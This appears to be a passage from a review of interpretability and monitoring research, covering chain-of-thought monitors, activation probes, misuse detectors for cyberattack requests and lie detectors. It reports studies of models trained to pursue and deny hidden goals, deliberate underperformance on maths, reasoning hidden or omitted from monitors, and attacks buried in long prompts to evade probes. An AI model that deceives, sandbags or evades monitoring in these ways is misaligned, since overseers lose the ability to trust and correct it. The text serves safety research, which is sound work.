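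Tests across many features suggest that such graphs are useful but incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of disabling the first feature. The graphs' predictions were much worse for effects many layers later. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt.

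*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies a more specific fault, using a small logical network with a known mechanism. A cross-layer transcoder could replace a chain of several steps in that network with a sum of single steps that gave the same behaviour, and the usual penalty on active features can encourage this. The fault would tend to hide a step like Texas rather than add a false one, so it does little to weaken the Dallas result. However, a graph with no intermediate step is poor evidence that the model used none.

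### From decoding an answer to steering it

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to build, and a probe's direction provides a hypothesis that takes less work to test. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses probe directions to investigate whether models settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. Five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models answered two-choice questions from four tasks, such as judging whether a sentence contained an anachronism.

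The probe's direction w was the mean activation at the last token before the reasoning for questions the model went on to answer "yes", minus the same mean for those it answered "no". On new questions, the probe's AUROC at the best layer was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was lowest on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), where the models generally gained most from writing out their reasoning.

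Cox and colleagues report no text-only baseline, but the models' mistakes give some idea of how well one would work. Gemma 2 2B answered the anachronism questions correctly 77% of the time, while the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.997. Using only the correct answers to predict Gemma's would have worked much less well. But a text classifier trained on Gemma's answers might have learned its typical mistakes.

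To test whether the direction w affects the answer, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer. They added αw at one layer for every token the model wrote, with strengths α of up to 20. As a control, they used random directions of the same length at right angles to w.

Steering along w changed more answers than steering along random directions, the control, for every model and task. The random directions also changed many answers. Their share generally levelled off near 50%, as it would if the model had begun to guess. Random directions changed fewer answers in the two largest models, which made the advantage of w clearer. Strong steering also produced many responses with no readable answer, which the reported rates exclude.

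In one steered response, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer. Cox and colleagues cite such coherent inventions as evidence that steering did more than damage the model's reasoning. But the reasoning in many responses had evidently broken down. Of the 200 responses they sampled to check the consistency of their language-model judge, the judge had labeled 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow.

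The experiment also does not show when the answer was fixed. Cox and colleagues note that the steering continued through the tokens that state the answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards one option. The steering also started only after the token the probe had read, so it never changed the state in which the probe found the answer. The results support the claim that a direction readable before the reasoning can influence the answer later. To show that the earlier state itself determines the answer, a researcher would need to change only that state and let the model continue normally.

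The same steps gave a different result for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason before answering. On anachronisms, its probe still had an AUROC above 0.9, but steering changed a negligible number of answers compared with the control. The answer was therefore readable early on, but steering gave no evidence that the model used it. A different intervention might still provide such evidence.

### When the right answer comes from the wrong mechanism

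An intervention can put a model into a state that it would never reach by itself. Suppose all of a model's natural states lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from (0, 0). In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found departures from the natural range with three common methods. They note that some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15. A departure is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate parts of the network that play no role on ordinary inputs.

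Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to unnatural states. By switching the pathways off, the researchers could tell which interventions depended on them. They used distributed alignment search, which learns which direction in the model's internal state to swap between prompts so that the model gives the intended answer. Some types of pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. With these types, when the model had to choose "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the search's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways.

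Measuring how far the edited state was from natural ones did not identify these false successes. A better check limited later neurons to the values they take when the model gives the same answer naturally, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. This check had an AUROC of at least 0.82 for those same types of pathway, but was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its usual range.

The problem may be uncommon in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of search on subject–verb agreement, after Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to be the real ones. A researcher who searches for any direction that works should therefore be more suspicious of success than one who tests a direction chosen beforehand.

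Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided one source of unnatural states by rotating an activation without changing its length. They took the last activation of a prompt that asked for a direct answer and rotated it towards a direction built from reasoning on the same question. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised average accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for ordinary reasoning. Rotating towards the average of states that had failed to produce the right answer lowered accuracy to 9%, so the effect depended on the direction, not just on the activation being changed. Rotating towards an average direction for the whole task left accuracy at 46%.

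However, the researchers had chosen the successful states by checking them against the correct answers. On a yes-or-no question, a state could qualify just by making the model more likely to output the right word. The high accuracy shows that such states exist, but it isn't evidence that the model had already solved the questions.

Random directions of equal length are a useful minimum control, but the model's states may hardly vary along most of them. A stricter control would use a direction of the same length that separates the same prompts by an unrelated property. If that direction changed as many answers, the test would give no particular reason to think the original direction represents the answer.

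Backup components cause the opposite error, making a useful part look unnecessary. Suppose either of two attention heads can produce an answer by itself, and M measures the model's preference for that answer. Barez and colleagues define

necessity = 1 − M(without the part) / M(whole model)

sufficiency = M(with only the part) / M(whole model).

If M is 8 for the whole model and stays at 8 when either head is active without the other, each head has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. Disabling both heads would show that the model needs at least one of them. Other components can also start compensating only after a part is removed, so a small effect from removing it is weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

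A steering vector may also act like an extra instruction. After an edited description changed a reward for even numbers into a penalty, Claude Opus 4.6 chose more odd numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests that Opus may have responded as it would to a new sentence in the prompt. Adding such a sentence and comparing the effects would test this, though similar effects wouldn't show which account was right.

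Where an intervention works can help test an explanation. In a separate experiment on rhyming, Lindsey and colleagues steered Haiku at different tokens to replace its planned last word. This worked only at the line break, where the plan appeared in the graph. If the steering had acted as a general instruction to use the new word, it would probably have worked at other tokens too.

Finally, an intervention that changes the answer may also have damaged many other behaviours. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring these effects and calculating the intervention's specificity, which is the target behaviour's share of the total effect. If disabling some heads lowers a score for naming capitals by 6 points and lowers scores for arithmetic and grammar by 1 point each, the specificity is 6/8, or 0.75. They also recommend disabling random components of the same size for comparison. *From Approximation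 to Emergence* (2026) adds that the effect should hold on examples that were not used to find the mechanism. For the Dallas circuit, that would mean predicting the results of swaps for new cities and states before running them.

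## Comparing readers of the chain of thought with probes on the reasoning model

A chain-of-thought monitor is a model that reads another model's written reasoning, usually with the prompt and the answer, and scores it for properties such as an intention to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations recommended investing in such monitors, but warned that they miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way may be fragile.

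A monitor of this kind relies on the assumptions that the written reasoning matters to the answer and that it is legible. If an agent can plan a password theft without writing any steps, its text may contain nothing for the monitor to find. The monitor might also miss the meaning of a plan written in private abbreviations.

### Predicting an answer before the model states it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested the first assumption on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered four-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The researchers cut each chain of thought at successive points and tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways:

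- An attention probe gives every token so far a learned weight, averages the activations from one layer using those weights, and predicts one of the four options. The researchers trained it on MMLU reasoning cut at random points, with the model's own final answers as labels.
- Forced answering ends the reasoning early and makes the same model answer at once. The prediction comes from its scores for the four letters.
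- The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the question, the options and the reasoning so far. Its instructions were to infer the model's choice without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing as if undecided after it has become confident of its answer. To compare the datasets, they fitted a curve to each method's accuracy and averaged the difference in slope:

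gap = average of |slope(probe) − slope(monitor)|.

If a probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over the whole chain of thought, and a monitor's rises steadily from 0.25 to 0.95, their slopes are 0.1 and 0.7, a gap of 0.6. Position here runs from 0 at the start of the chain to 1 at the end.

| Model and dataset | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
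| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A gap near zero means more text helped both methods about equally, even if one was well ahead throughout. The contrast between datasets is very clear for R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA was still about half its gap on MMLU.

One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned more than 90% probability to option B before R1 had written anything, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe at first favoured the correct answer for Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the question as being about Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed.

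Boppana and colleagues also counted moments when R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 of 522 MMLU responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and 4.5% in the others. They write in the abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, which overstates a difference of about two to one. Within a response, the timing of these moments was not consistently related to changes in the probe's confidence.

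### Why the probe was ahead of the monitor

Besides having access to activations, the probe had learned from R1's answers to thousands of questions, while the monitor had only a prompt. The monitor was also instructed that "N/A" was better than guessing too early, whereas the probe always had to choose an option. If "N/A" counts as a miss, a cautious monitor will have low accuracy early on, even where the text contains useful hints.

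These rules suit the researchers' aim of finding when the text reveals a commitment, but they prevent the monitor from using the easiest way to predict R1's answer, which is to answer the question itself. R1 and Gemini have learned many of the same facts, so on an easy question Gemini could often predict R1's choice before R1 wrote anything. The probe could use anything in R1's activations that pointed to the right option. Its early success therefore doesn't show that R1 had already settled on an answer internally, and differences in question difficulty alone could explain part of the contrast between MMLU and GPQA.

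The paper's controls address other problems. A probe trained on random labels scored 28.2% on MMLU, about chance, while the probe trained on real labels scored 88.0%. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe reads out information and does no extra computation. But random labels remove any relationship that a probe could learn, so this control can't show whether the real probe reads the answer or works it out. A linear probe on single tokens scored only 31.9%, so the answer was evidently not available in a simple form at every token, though it may have been at a few, including some in the question.

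Several further controls would help separate the explanations:

- Fine-tune a language model on R1's answers, once with only the question and once with the reasoning so far. This removes the monitor's disadvantage in training and shows how much comes from the question alone.
- Add a cross-model baseline, with the same attention probe on another model's activations.
- Score all the methods on questions that R1 gets wrong, where a reader that simply knows the right answer will fail.
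- Run R1 repeatedly on the same question and keep pairs of runs that end in different answers. Before the first written token, the two runs have the same activations apart from rounding, so no method can tell them apart. The test is whether the probe separates them sooner than a trained text reader does.

Forced answering helps with some of these problems. It needs no labels, and the answer comes from R1 itself, so the result can't be due to a probe's training or capacity. When the probe and the forced answer disagreed at the start of the reasoning on MMLU, the forced answer matched R1's final answer more often than the probe's prediction did. This is good evidence that R1 could have given many of its answers with little or no written reasoning.

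It is weaker evidence that R1 had already decided, because the added prompt makes R1 produce an answer at that moment, which it might not otherwise have done. Someone who can say at once that 7 × 8 is 56 has not necessarily thought of 56 before being asked. To show that an early internal answer influences the later one, researchers have to intervene, as Cox and colleagues did in their steering experiments.

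A forced answer that differs from the eventual one is also hard to interpret, because interrupting a model can itself disrupt it. For two smaller models trained on R1's outputs, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) measured this kind of disruption in Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether an assistant should speak in a group conversation or stay silent. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards those made with the full text, so the content had some influence, though less than truncation alone would suggest.

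The results also varied with model size. On MMLU, the probe could predict larger models' answers earlier, and smaller models in the R1 family showed a smaller gap between probe and monitor in the first half of the reasoning. This is consistent with the forced-answering result, since a model that stores more facts depends less on writing out its steps.

### Detecting answers that follow a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion or a tag marking one option as correct. They called a model's reasoning motivated if the model chose the hinted option only when it had the hint, and aligned if it chose that option both times. The label depends on how the model answers without the hint, so a transcript of the hinted run alone isn't enough to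 determine it.

The researchers trained one set of probes on activations from just before the reasoning and another on activations at its end. These were more flexible than the linear probes described earlier. They predict the label of a new activation x from its similarity to labelled activations x′,

K(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)) / L),

where L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If M treats all directions equally and L is 1, two vectors at a distance of 2 have a similarity of 0.14. Over ten rounds of training, M gives more weight to the directions along which the predictions change most.

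The monitor, GPT-5-nano, received the hinted prompt, the reasoning, the answer and a description of the hint. It scored how likely the reasoning model was to have answered differently without the hint. For two of the three types of hint, the researchers left out reasoning that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". This removes the cases that would be easiest for a monitor and focuses the test on unacknowledged influence.

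Probes applied before the reasoning began had about the same AUROC as the monitor, which read the whole text. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did much better than the monitor for Qwen and Gemma, and slightly better for Llama. In a harder test that also included answers where the model resisted the hint, the early probes' average AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. They could therefore give a useful warning before the model starts reasoning.

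As in *Reasoning Theater*, the probes had training labels and the monitor did not. Someone could also detect many motivated responses without access to the model, by flagging every response where the hinted option is wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-choice questions correctly without a hint and follows every hint it receives. Hinting at each option in turn gives 100 aligned responses and 300 motivated ones. The rule catches 280 of the 300 and wrongly flags 20 of the 100, for an AUROC of about 0.87. Real models resist some hints, so the figure would differ, but anyone who can answer the questions could use the same rule. Mirtaheri and Belkin say future work should examine whether models process correct and misleading hints differently.

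The trained text reader and the cross-model baseline suggested for R1 would be useful here too. Reporting results separately for correct and incorrect hints would also remove most of the shortcut.

### Why a late probe may read back the text

A probe at the end of the reasoning has a further advantage, because it may simply recover the arguments and conclusion the model has just written.

In Mendi and Bent's experiments, a late probe did much better than an early one. Before Qwen3-8B had reasoned about whether to speak, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, against 0.631 for a classifier that used only the input text. At the end of the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. For a version of Qwen trained to decide without reasoning, a probe on the prompt alone scored 0.997, while the text classifier scored 0.621. The early probe can therefore detect a decision that is already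 present, which makes its weak result for the reasoning model more informative.

Mendi and Bent also trained probes to identify the reason for speaking, such as correcting a factual error or defining a term. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's predictions matched the reason Qwen had written better than the reason that actually applied to the conversation. The match with the written reason largely disappeared when the probe used activations from before the reasoning. The late probe could therefore have been recovering the explanation Qwen had just produced.

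The same could be true of Mirtaheri and Belkin's late probes. A model defending a hinted answer might argue less directly or skip the best alternative, and their keyword filter would not remove these signs. GPT-5-nano did worse with the same text, but a reader trained to recognise the signs might not do worse. The early probes avoid this problem because there is no reasoning yet for them to read, though they can still use the question and the hint.

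Another of their experiments suggests that probes can do more than read back the model's answer. Probes at the end of the reasoning recovered the hinted option from Qwen and Gemma with more than 86% accuracy, and accuracy stayed high even when the model had not chosen that option. In one layer of Qwen, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. This pattern suggests that Qwen drew on the hint again as it approached its answer, although a probe cannot show that the hint influenced the choice. The hint was also still in the prompt, so the probes did not reveal anything hidden from a text reader.

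### Reasoning that models no longer write down

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed three types of test for the chain of thought. An intervention test changes something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and checks whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. A process test checks whether the monitor can identify how the model reached its answer. An outcome-property test checks whether the monitor can detect some property of the result, such as a hidden flaw in code.

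Their measure, g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor flags by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative cases scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. The score depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a low score could mean the reasoning lacks the information or the monitor failed to use it. Chance variation between runs also complicates intervention tests, because an answer may change for reasons unrelated to the hint. The 2026 release of these tests, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, added a filter for cases dominated by this noise.

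OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two indirect measures that correspond roughly to the two assumptions behind a monitor. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. The second, controllability, is how well it can shape its reasoning text when told to, for example by leaving out a topic. Performance without written reasoning improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity (uncertainty about the next token). Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

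In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly poor at controlling their reasoning, and that further training and longer reasoning made them worse at it. The November result suggests that the effect depends on the kind of training, so models' poor control over their reasoning is not a permanent safeguard.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent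 models were also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. They did this when explicitly instructed to, and AISI gives no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which limits how far the GPQA result from *Reasoning Theater* applies to them. R1 seemed to need its written steps on GPQA questions, but a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without written steps would probably treat many of those questions as R1 treated MMLU. This trend may be hard to avoid because lower perplexity is a standard aim of training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that improving perplexity consistently makes models better at working without written reasoning, and asks every leading company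 to publish how the two are related in its own models.

Training can also make a chain of thought easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output, as measured by mutual information. This stage needs no labels or monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular detector. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to hide its reasoning from a monitor. In models without this problem, it helped both monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

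However, reasoning can be informative about an answer without having produced it. A model could compute its answer before writing anything, state it in the first sentence of its reasoning, and score well on this measure. Bakker and Anwar also found that their training made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, which is some evidence against that outcome. An early statement of the answer would still be useful to a monitor that only has to predict a harmful response. But a researcher who wants to know how the model reached its answer would still have to test whether changing the written steps changes the answer.

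## Choosing a monitor for misuse and deception

Whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack is a property of its text, so a company that wants to block such requests doesn't need to know how its chatbot would have worked out an answer. A probe on the chatbot's activations can detect these requests with little extra compute because the chatbot has already processed the text. A probe that does this well is useful, but its success is weak evidence about the model's mind. Whether a statement is a lie, however, depends on what the model believes, so a lie detector needs both good accuracy and evidence that its scores depend on those beliefs.

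### What misuse probes cost and what they miss

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Running a probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper than prompting a language model to classify each request. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro when those models were prompted to classify requests. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini.

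Most of the difficulty came from inputs unlike the training data. Most of the probes had trained on no very long prompts, but one test used prompts of up to about a million tokens, with the harmful request placed before, after or among harmless code. Averaging a probe's scores over such a prompt hides the request. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tokens score 0.9 and the rest score 0.01. The average is only 0.019. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, dealt with this by computing a moving average,

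m(t) = 0.5 s(t) + 0.5 m(t − 1),

where s(t) is the score of token t, and using its highest value. If the ten tokens are next to each other, that value is about 0.90. The drawback is that a long harmless prompt also has many more chances to produce one high value. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns |
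|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

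Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. No detector was best on every kind of input. The preferred probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. For attacks that used well-known jailbreak templates, the probe missed 2% and Flash missed 9%.

The overall ranking depends on how heavily each type of error is weighted. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary requests 10 times as heavily as missed attacks and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on harmless security questions. With these weights, the weighted error was 2.64% for the preferred probe and 2.04% for Flash. A company that cared more about missed attacks might choose a different detector.

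Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with trained text classifiers, using requests for help with biological weapons. Their moving-average probe performed between two text classifiers that needed about 2% and 9% as much computation as the chatbot. They put the probe's own computation at 0.1%, though this figure is only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret. A classifier made by retraining only the chatbot's last layer needed about 4% on the same assumptions and did about as well as a text classifier that needed 25%.

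These savings matter at the scale of a commercial chatbot. The text classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) instead starts with a linear probe, followed by a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier.

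### From error rates to alarms

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a chatbot receives a million short requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. With the error rates in the table, the preferred probe would catch 91 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so about one alarm in 78 would be real. Flash would also catch 91 attacks and would flag about 3,000 harmless requests.

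A company can reduce both the cost and the false alarms by sending only the flagged requests to Flash. Cunningham and colleagues give the cost per request as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2,

where f is the share of harmless requests that reach the second stage. If the probe costs 1 unit and Flash costs 10,000, the total is 1 + 0.007 × 10,000 = 71 units, about 140 times cheaper than using Flash for everything. If the two detectors made independent errors, the pair would catch 84 attacks with only 21 false alarms. If they tended to make the same errors, the pair would catch up to 91 attacks, but up to 3,000 false alarms would remain. Real detectors probably fall somewhere in between, since a harmless question about a famous hack could fool both.

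Kramár and colleagues used a less strict rule, which accepts the probe's decision when the score is very low or very high and sends only the requests with scores in between to Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

AUROC can hide these differences because it includes false-alarm rates that no company would accept. Cunningham and colleagues therefore measured performance only at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues that a high AUROC alone can't support a claim about alarms. It cites a critic model with an AUROC of 0.94 whose warnings could make an agent less successful when they triggered interventions.

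### The same denial from two models

Lie detectors have often learned to detect something other than lies. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), probes have detected negation, how probable the text was, scenarios that involve deception, and writing style. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a study of Llama 3.3 70B, raises the possibility that its own probe partly detects text about deception.

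A decisive test would keep the text the same and change only whether the model is lying, so text monitors and observer probes could do no better than chance.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes to detect statements that a model believes are false, whatever its intentions. Their 163,016 training transcripts include honest ones for comparison and ones with falsehoods that a reader can identify from the transcript or from common knowledge, such as an assistant misreporting a tool's result. Other models wrote almost all of the transcripts. The main probe is a small transformer that takes activations from six layers at every token in the last question and reply. To score a reply, the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The score is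 the difference between the two results.

They then tested the probes on models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two of these models denied having a particular goal, but only one of them was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the AUROC was 0.995. At cut-offs set on data like the training data, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

### Whether the probe detects lies or fine-tuning

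In this test, all the lies came from one fine-tuned model and all the honest denials from another, so any consistent difference between the models could have separated the lies from the denials. Each model had its own probe, trained on that model's activations for the same transcripts, and the two probes' scores may have been on different scales. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the transcripts as "structurally identical", but their wording could still have differed. The lies also came from the model whose probe did best. However, the probes had no training labels for hidden goals, so they could not have learned from the labels to tell the two models apart.

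Comparing denials within a single model removes differences between models and between probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each of eight models about its own hidden goal and about goals that only the others had. For five models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two models that secretly assumed the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately failed maths questions in English. But the lies and honest denials were now about different topics. A probe that detected whether a question was about the model's fine-tuning would do well on both this comparison and the one between two models.

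The paper's best control changes one line of the instructions and keeps the weights the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend Bird Labs, a fictional provider of computing power, when its instructions said the user was an enterprise customer. For users on the free tier, it behaved like the original model. It denied having the goal to both kinds of user, but only its denials to enterprise customers were lies. When asked whether it was supposed to mention a particular company, it said no to both, and the probe's scores were 7.50 for the enterprise customer and −14.34 for the free user.

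Over many such questions, the probe separated the enterprise lies from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. The same comparison for free users gave an AUROC of 0.745, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials about Bird Labs. The fine-tuning topic therefore can't explain most of the result, but it may explain some of it. A probe that responded only to lies should have scored about 0.5 for free users, unless the model still partly believed it had the goal.

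The probe might instead detect when a question makes the model represent its hidden goal, whether or not the model lies about it. Researchers could test this with the Bird Labs model, because its developers also trained it to reveal the goal when a user gives a password. Low probe scores on these confessions would be good evidence that the probe responds to the lie.

The model's own output probabilities worked about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the log-probability of "Yes" from that of "No". This difference had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Detecting these lies therefore required running the model that told them, but not reading its activations.

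The researchers also kept only the lies in which the model's reasoning mentioned the hidden goal. They removed that reasoning before using the probe, so the probe couldn't rely on it. Even so, the results may not apply to lies that a model tells without reasoning about them. The selection also makes the probe's failure on the maths model harder to explain. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not have believed it had the goal when asked, although it had stated the goal in its reasoning. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an earlier maths question and the model's answer to it. That fits their explanation, but the example may have made the goal easier to detect for other reasons.

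Both methods also missed many lies, despite the good median AUROC. With a false-alarm rate of at most 2%, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies across the eight models, and the output probabilities caught 39%.

In a separate test of sabotage by AI agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that saw only the agent's actions.

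### Why other studies found less

Seven of the eight models came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which reported much worse results. Cooney et al. were mainly concerned that a model trained to make a false statement might not be lying, because it might come to believe the statement or repeat it without any belief at all. They checked the models' reasoning and their behavior on new tasks for evidence of belief. For example, one model denied knowing the user's gender but used feminine forms for the user in a French translation of their account of a trip to the bakery.

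A probe like the one in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) of 0.85 on models prompted to lie. On models trained to lie, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was that the cut-off set on ordinary conversations no longer worked. Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in the original study. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

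Cooney and colleagues' own probe, trained on answers to "did you lie?", did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and an AUROC of 0.75. A language model that judged both the reasoning and the answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this comparison favours the judge because the researchers had used the reasoning to decide which lies to include.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.94 on versions of the same seven models, compared with 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' probe. They attribute about half or more of the improvement to their probe's design, which uses many layers and tokens, but the studies also differed in their training data and questions. The 0.94 also comes from a test in which the probe had access to the reasoning, where the model often states its goal. Without the reasoning, the median for these seven models was 0.90. The newer probes are probably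 better, but the comparison doesn't show exactly how much better.

*AuditBench* (2026) tested whether tools that use a model's internals help an investigator who doesn't know what the model is hiding. It gave an AI investigator 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and varied the investigator's tools. The investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model and collected its responses. Anthropic says that interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier models. It also says that tools which produced accurate evidence when tested alone often didn't help the investigator, which might not use them or might draw the wrong conclusion. These results are compatible with *Telling FIBS*, where the researchers already knew which goals to ask about, but they mean that a good lie detector may be of little help in finding an unknown goal.

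Researchers also disagree about whether one probe can detect every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 9B, using pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of training facts. On ten test datasets, a probe trained with standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe reached 0.721. Choosing a probe for each dataset from a set designed for different kinds of deception raised the average to 0.797.

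The last figure is too optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe by its performance on the test data. But some of the differences are too large to be explained by that selection alone. On one dataset about lying under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, well below chance, while a probe trained with instructions about pressure scored 0.697. The larger training set in *Telling FIBS* may have partly overcome this problem. A company should still test a probe on the kind of deception it is worried about.

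### When to use text, activations or both

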